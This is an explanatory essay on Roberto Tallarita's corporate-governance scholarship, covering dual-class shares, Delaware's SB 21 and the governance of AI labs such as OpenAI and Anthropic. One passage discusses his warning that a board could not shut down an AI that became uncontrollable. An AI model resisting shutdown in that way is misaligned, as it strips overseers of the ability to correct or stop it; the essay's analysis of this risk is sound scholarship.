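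In companies with dual-class shares, a proposal may have no chance even if most investors want it. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one, the founder needs only a little over 9 percent of the shares to win every vote. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 10 percent of American companies going public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35 percent in 2025. Most of the recent increase has come from founder-led technology companies backed by venture capital.

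Defenders of dual-class shares often say they are tailored to each company. In the textbook account, the founders bargain with an investment bank, which stands in for future shareholders, and they agree on the terms that suit the company best. If a founder takes too much power, investors pay less for the shares.

Tallarita tested this account in *Dual-Class Contracting* (2024) by studying how companies choose the gap in voting power between their share classes, which they can set anywhere they like. He collected the charters of almost 300 companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1996 and 2022. He also surveyed lawyers from firms that had represented more than two-thirds of the American dual-class companies that went public in the previous decade. In his summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Dual Class Contracting* (2024), he reports that the lawyers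 described great uncertainty about how unequal votes affect the share price, and that companies tend to follow "market norms" instead of working out what fits them. This doesn't prove that the usual gap is a bad one, but it makes it harder to argue that a structure must suit a company because the company chose it.

Broughman (2025), a law professor at Vanderbilt, replied that the same charter can give founders very different amounts of power, because they keep different amounts of stock when their companies go public. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and other shares carry one, a founder who keeps 5 percent of the shares has about 34 percent of the votes, while one who keeps 20 percent has about 71 percent. Broughman's data on chief executive turnover show that voting control varies more than the charters alone would suggest. He also points out that companies with dual-class shares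 may differ from other companies in ways researchers can't see.

Broughman's point about stock is good, but it doesn't invalidate the lawyers' answers, which suggest that companies do little tailoring when they write their charters. Pierluigi Matera and David Berger wrote another reply, *Performance Leads Governance*, whose title puts a company's results ahead of its voting rules. Tallarita describes both replies as insightful.

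### The price of Delaware's reform

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder depend on the courts to stop the founder from taking advantage of them. In the years before 2025, Delaware's courts expanded their review of deals between companies and their controlling shareholders. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and others called for more companies to leave Delaware. Hamdani and Kastiel (2026) describe how fear of a mass departure led Delaware's legislature to take up Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in February 2025. The bill became law within weeks.

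SB 21 made it easier for controlling shareholders to protect a deal from challenge. Previously, they needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid close review. Either one is now enough for most deals, although a controller who wants to buy out all the other shareholders still needs both. The law also restricted the company records that shareholders can demand when thinking of suing.

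Supporters hoped the reform would reduce wasteful litigation, in which case share prices should have risen. Critics expected it to help controllers enrich themselves. For *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (2025), Khoo and Tallarita ran event studies to see which side investors believed. An event study measures how far share prices depart from what the rest of the market would predict. If shares in Delaware companies fell by 0.4 percent around the announcement while shares in similar companies elsewhere rose by 1 percent (invented figures), the news would seem to have lowered the Delaware companies' share prices by 1.4 percent.

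Khoo and Tallarita compared Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest public American companies incorporated elsewhere. Delaware companies did about 1.4 percent worse when the bill was announced, or $140 million for a company worth $10 billion. The losses were concentrated in companies with dual-class shares or large shareholders, particularly those with a voting block above 15 percent, as one would expect if investors were worried about controllers. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law & Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) explains that investors who expect a controller to take value from them demand a higher return, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

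An earlier event study, *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, April 2025), found instead that shares in Delaware companies and in other companies had moved in much the same way since the bill's introduction. An effect of 1.4 percent is small enough to depend on which days and companies a study includes. The pattern across companies supports Khoo and Tallarita's finding, since there is no reason for a random dip in Delaware shares to hit controlled companies hardest. However, many dual-class companies are technology firms, so bad news for technology in those few days could have produced some of that pattern.

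## How did he come to write about AI labs, and what did he argue?

Founders with dual-class shares are hard to remove because they hold the votes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had no such protection in November 2023, and his board still failed to get rid of him.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. When it needed more money than donors would give, it set up for-profit subsidiaries and sold stakes in them to investors, who agreed to cap their profits. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole organisation and had no duty to make money for those investors.

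On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it to lead a new research lab. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter the same day threatening to follow them. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

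Less than two weeks later, on 5 December, the *Harvard Business Review* published Tallarita's essay *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. AI was a new subject for him. Harvard Law School's notice of his appointment earlier that year, *Roberto Tallarita named an assistant professor of law at Harvard*, does not list it among his research topics. He doesn't seem to have explained the change anywhere. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had just tested a question he had worked on for years, which is whether a company can keep to a social goal when it could make a lot of money by dropping it. This is an inference, but it fits the essay's abstract, in which Tallarita asks whether AI safety can help clarify old problems of corporate governance.

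### Why profit tends to win

The essay starts from a conflict between profit and safety. A lab that delays a product to test it may lose customers to a faster rival, while much of the harm from an unsafe product would fall on people who own no part of the lab. Tallarita concludes that a company serious about a social purpose can't use ordinary corporate governance. It has to limit the power of both its investors and its executives, according to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors.

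OpenAI had tried to do this. Tallarita thinks such structures will struggle anyway, because of what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains how this works in a public company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shares in a clean company trade at $100 and a bidder who plans to make it dirty offers $110. An investor with 100 shares makes $1,000 by selling. She may dislike pollution, but her few shares almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so she sells, and other investors do the same. Directors who want to keep their jobs will therefore make the company dirty before a bidder does.

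Nobody could make a bid like that for OpenAI, because the nonprofit controlled it, but Microsoft could hire its people. *What Corporate Governance for AI?* (Gatti, 2024) summarises Tallarita's argument that hiring Altman and his team would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Most of an AI lab's value lies in what its employees know, and they can resign. Once they work somewhere else, the lab's charter no longer applies to what they build.

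The *Harvard Law Review* chapter adds a reason why so many employees were willing to leave. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity and was arranging a deal that would let them sell some of it. The deal closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. While Altman was out, investors were backing away from the deal and considering marking their stakes down to zero. OpenAI had shielded its board from shareholders but then given shareholders' incentives to its employees and its supplier of computing power, and it couldn't operate without either. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". It acknowledges that its account of their motives is speculative, and loyalty to Altman or anger at a badly explained dismissal may have counted for as much as money. Still, the usual view of employees as needing protection from the pursuit of profit fits OpenAI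 poorly.

Tallarita also doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. According to Gatti's review, he suggests that the people who planned OpenAI's structure had no real incentive to make its limits on profit airtight, given how much money was going in. The caps were loose enough, at up to 100 times the investment, that someone who put in $10 million could still take out $1 billion. If a lab did bind itself perfectly, he expects investors would prefer rivals with vaguer commitments. The careful lab would then have less money for chips and researchers, and someone else would build the most advanced systems.

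OpenAI's later history supports him here. The company justified its move towards a more conventional structure by arguing that donations and capped profits could not pay for AGI.

### Better boards and uncontrollable machines

None of this leads Tallarita to dismiss corporate governance altogether. He wants companies to keep experimenting, and he has some advice for them.

Tallarita argues that a director whom investors can't fire is less likely to do what they want, but has no particular reason to do what is best for society either. He suggests outside scrutiny of board decisions and incentives tied to the social goal. He also thinks the best hope for private governance, if there is one, is to make safety profitable, because he expects using greed and ambition to work better than trying to suppress them.

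This is the least developed part of the essay, and it is in tension with his own research. He and Bebchuk had found that bonuses tied to social goals were narrow and hard for outsiders to check. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers paying AI staff in shares that depend on a safety record, but notes a further problem. Such awards usually run for about three years, and the harm from a researcher's work might take much longer to appear. The chapter also considers bonds that a company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would want to buy them.

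Tallarita recommends making board composition a top priority and seeking more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks of AI differently from the people building it and from one another. He thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little because so many members were AI experts, and that its replacement, with more people from mainstream business, might have too little as well. He also recommends that boards reward directors who put in the time and argue openly.

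The essay then turns to what its abstract calls "one dire warning", which depends on the economic concept of residual control rights. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who has the power to decide when something unforeseen comes up. Residual control rights are that power. If a bakery rents an oven and the lease doesn't cover converting it from gas to electricity, the oven's owner decides whether the baker may do so. Corporate governance works largely by giving such rights to somebody, usually the board, and trusting them to use those rights when needed.

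For most assets, a board's legal right to shut them down is a reasonable safeguard. A board that learns of a fault in a factory can close the factory. But Tallarita argues that this right would be useless if an AI became uncontrollable, because the board could not make it shut down. He therefore calls for governments to move quickly to impose extraordinary legal controls, like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He thinks good corporate governance can help in the meantime.

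The warning is sound, but it isn't enough to make his case for government. A regulator who ordered a shutdown after control was lost would have the same trouble as the board. Somebody must therefore act earlier, and a board can do that too, by refusing to train or release a system. His argument about capital makes a better case for government. A lab that holds back alone may lose its investors to a rival, but if a law holds every lab back, investors have no rival to move to, at least within one country.

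He also wrote in 2023 that researchers agreed that human-level AI was imminent, a bold timeline for that year, and that the problem of aligning it with human values was real. Weiss (2026) quotes this in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* but writes more cautiously that many researchers expect a serious threat within a few years to a few decades.

Gatti, a corporate law scholar, likes the essay and accepts its main conclusion, but he notes that Tallarita offers no overall plan for combining profit with safety, and he doubts that one will be easy to find. Boards serve investors fairly well because managers' incentives already favour profit, but nothing comparable pushes managers towards safety. That leaves more specific contracts, but the lawyers who would write them work for managers and investors, so it's unclear who would represent the public. Gatti considers some possibilities, such as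 directors chosen by stakeholders, perhaps with a veto on sensitive matters, or a right for some stakeholders to sue on the company's behalf, but doesn't settle on any. Ideally, he would want countries to regulate together, and he was unsure whether the European Union's AI Act would encourage that or provoke resistance.

### Who can enforce a mission?

Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI at the start, sued it and Altman in February 2024 for abandoning its mission. Tallarita (2024) took his argument further in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, using the weaknesses of the suit to show how hard it is to enforce a social purpose. This second article has less theory than the first and is more useful to anyone designing a company.

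It was unclear whether the "founding agreement" that Musk wanted to enforce was a contract. Even if it was, it committed OpenAI to develop AGI for the public benefit only "when applicable", and the board would decide when that was. A careful donor could do better by forbidding specific actions, such as licensing the technology to a for-profit firm or giving executives stock options. But no contract can specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire her, and a lab with too many fixed rules couldn't compete, so the board will always keep a good deal of discretion.

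Tallarita next asked who would hold the board to its mission. Musk had to guess at much of what went on inside OpenAI, so Tallarita wanted AI labs to disclose roughly what public companies do, including executive pay, major contracts and deals with related parties. It was also doubtful that Musk had standing to sue. Normally only a state attorney general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and Tallarita thought attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to do it. He wanted labs to give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and a strong reason to use it. He borrowed the principle from James Madison, who wanted ambition to counteract ambition because people are not angels. Tallarita didn't know how to build such a mechanism for AI safety and conceded that the problem might be insoluble. He reasoned similarly in his later paper on Hohfeld, in which a duty exists only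 if somebody holds the matching right.

Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, shows why he worries. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the result. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and large enough groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that stockholders might well sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe.

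Musk is an imperfect example of Madison's principle. He was ambitious, but by then he also had a competing AI company, so he stood to gain from damaging OpenAI whether or not it was safe. Tallarita also notes that Musk had once wanted OpenAI to be partly for-profit. The dispute eventually reached a federal courtroom. In *Musk vs. Altman* (May 2026), the Berkeley law professor Gadinis concluded that AI safety "cannot be one man's job".

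### What the attorneys general did

Tallarita was too pessimistic about the attorneys general, at least in this case. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that made grants. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, wrote to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Both rejected the plan, and OpenAI completed a different one in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit still oversees it and holds a stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

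The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain, the group of critics behind the letter, picks out the most important ones in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Directors of the new company must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. The critics still thought the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original plan. Tyler Whitmer, another critic of the restructuring, takes a similar view in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* and regrets that the public lost exclusive nonprofit control over AGI.

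This episode also partly vindicates Tallarita, because the improvements came from public officials, and he had said the solution would have to come from them. The officials had unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. They have no such general authority over an ordinary public benefit corporation, so another lab could make the same change without asking them. California's attorney general has promised to watch OpenAI closely, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site.

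It's hard to know how much the new powers will matter in practice. The old board had more powers on paper, but in 2023 it used the greatest of them, dismissing a popular chief executive, and lasted five more days. But stopping one model is a smaller step, and employees may be less likely to resign over it.

### Would other structures do better?

Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Because every startup would have to comply, none would lose investors to a rival by doing so. The committee would also make it somebody's job to ask about safety. But if staff threatened to leave, the committee would be no better able to respond than OpenAI's board was in 2023, when that whole board was supposed to put the mission first.

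Tallarita fears that a board will give way to investors, while Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, fear that a board investors can't remove will do something rash. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes their main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and Unilever lost billions in market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to the business there so that sales could continue.

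Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board put investors' money at risk and also weakened safety efforts, since most of its members lost their seats and several safety researchers later left. They think this is less likely at Anthropic because a large enough majority of its investors can remove the trustees, but they recognise that this power may also make the trustees less effective at protecting safety.

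Tallarita could accept most of this. He also thinks independence from investors doesn't guarantee good judgement. Whether OpenAI's board overreached depends on whether it was right to dismiss Altman, and outsiders can't easily tell. In his 2024 article, Tallarita attributed the dismissal to safety concerns, which the board's announcement did not mention, but his point about who had the power holds whatever the board's reason was.

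Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, is more critical of unusual corporate structures than Tallarita. He thinks formal control matters less than which people the company can't do without, and he shows that even perfectly public-spirited directors may have to give in to those people. In his example, a startup's product would be worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with an extra safety feature. The startup's only investor threatens to cut off funding unless it releases the product now. The directors release it without the feature, because 5 is better than the 0 society would get if the company closed. If the product were worth minus 5 without the feature and 5 with it, they would let the company close, and society would lose the safe version. Only directors who refused to accept any avoidable risk could ignore the threat, and Weiss thinks they would also do harm, by blocking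 useful products.

Weiss and Tallarita differ more over outsiders on the board. Tallarita wants directors who don't think like the developers. Weiss replies, in effect, that such directors will often understand the technology less well than the founders, especially early on, and may miss dangers or see ones that aren't there. Both could be right about different risks, since a founder is probably better placed to notice that a model is behaving strangely, while an outsider is probably more able to ask whether the company should be selling it.

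Weiss also warns that investors and skilled staff may avoid companies with odd structures, which could slow down useful AI along with the dangerous kind. He would not make these structures a standard for other startups. Tallarita, by contrast, wants bold experiments, although he doesn't think governments should rely on them.

### What he has written on AI since

AI governance is now one of Tallarita's stated interests, but none of the recent papers on his Harvard Law School profile is a scholarly study of AI labs. His reputation on the subject so far comes from two articles for general readers, which law professors have cited and argued with.

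His more recent writing on AI is about how it affects people who think and write for a living. His newsletter, *Mostly Footnotes*, covers law, economics, philosophy and AI, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. At a Harvard event in November 2025, he and David Wakeling, who heads the AI group at the law firm A&O Shearman, discussed how junior lawyers use AI. A few days later Tallarita posted about lawyers and the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may end up spending more on it in total. Optimists hope this will happen with legal work. If AI cut the price of reviewing a contract from $1,000 to $250 and clients ordered five times as many reviews, their spending would rise from $1,000 to $1,250. Tallarita objects that we can't tell from the paradox who will make the money and who will lose out. The extra $250 could go to the partners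 or to the company that sells the software, while the associates who used to do the reviews lose their jobs.

In spring 2026 he published "Five Tentative Theses on Collaborating with AI", which begins with the anxiety many academics feel now that machines can do much of their thinking and writing.
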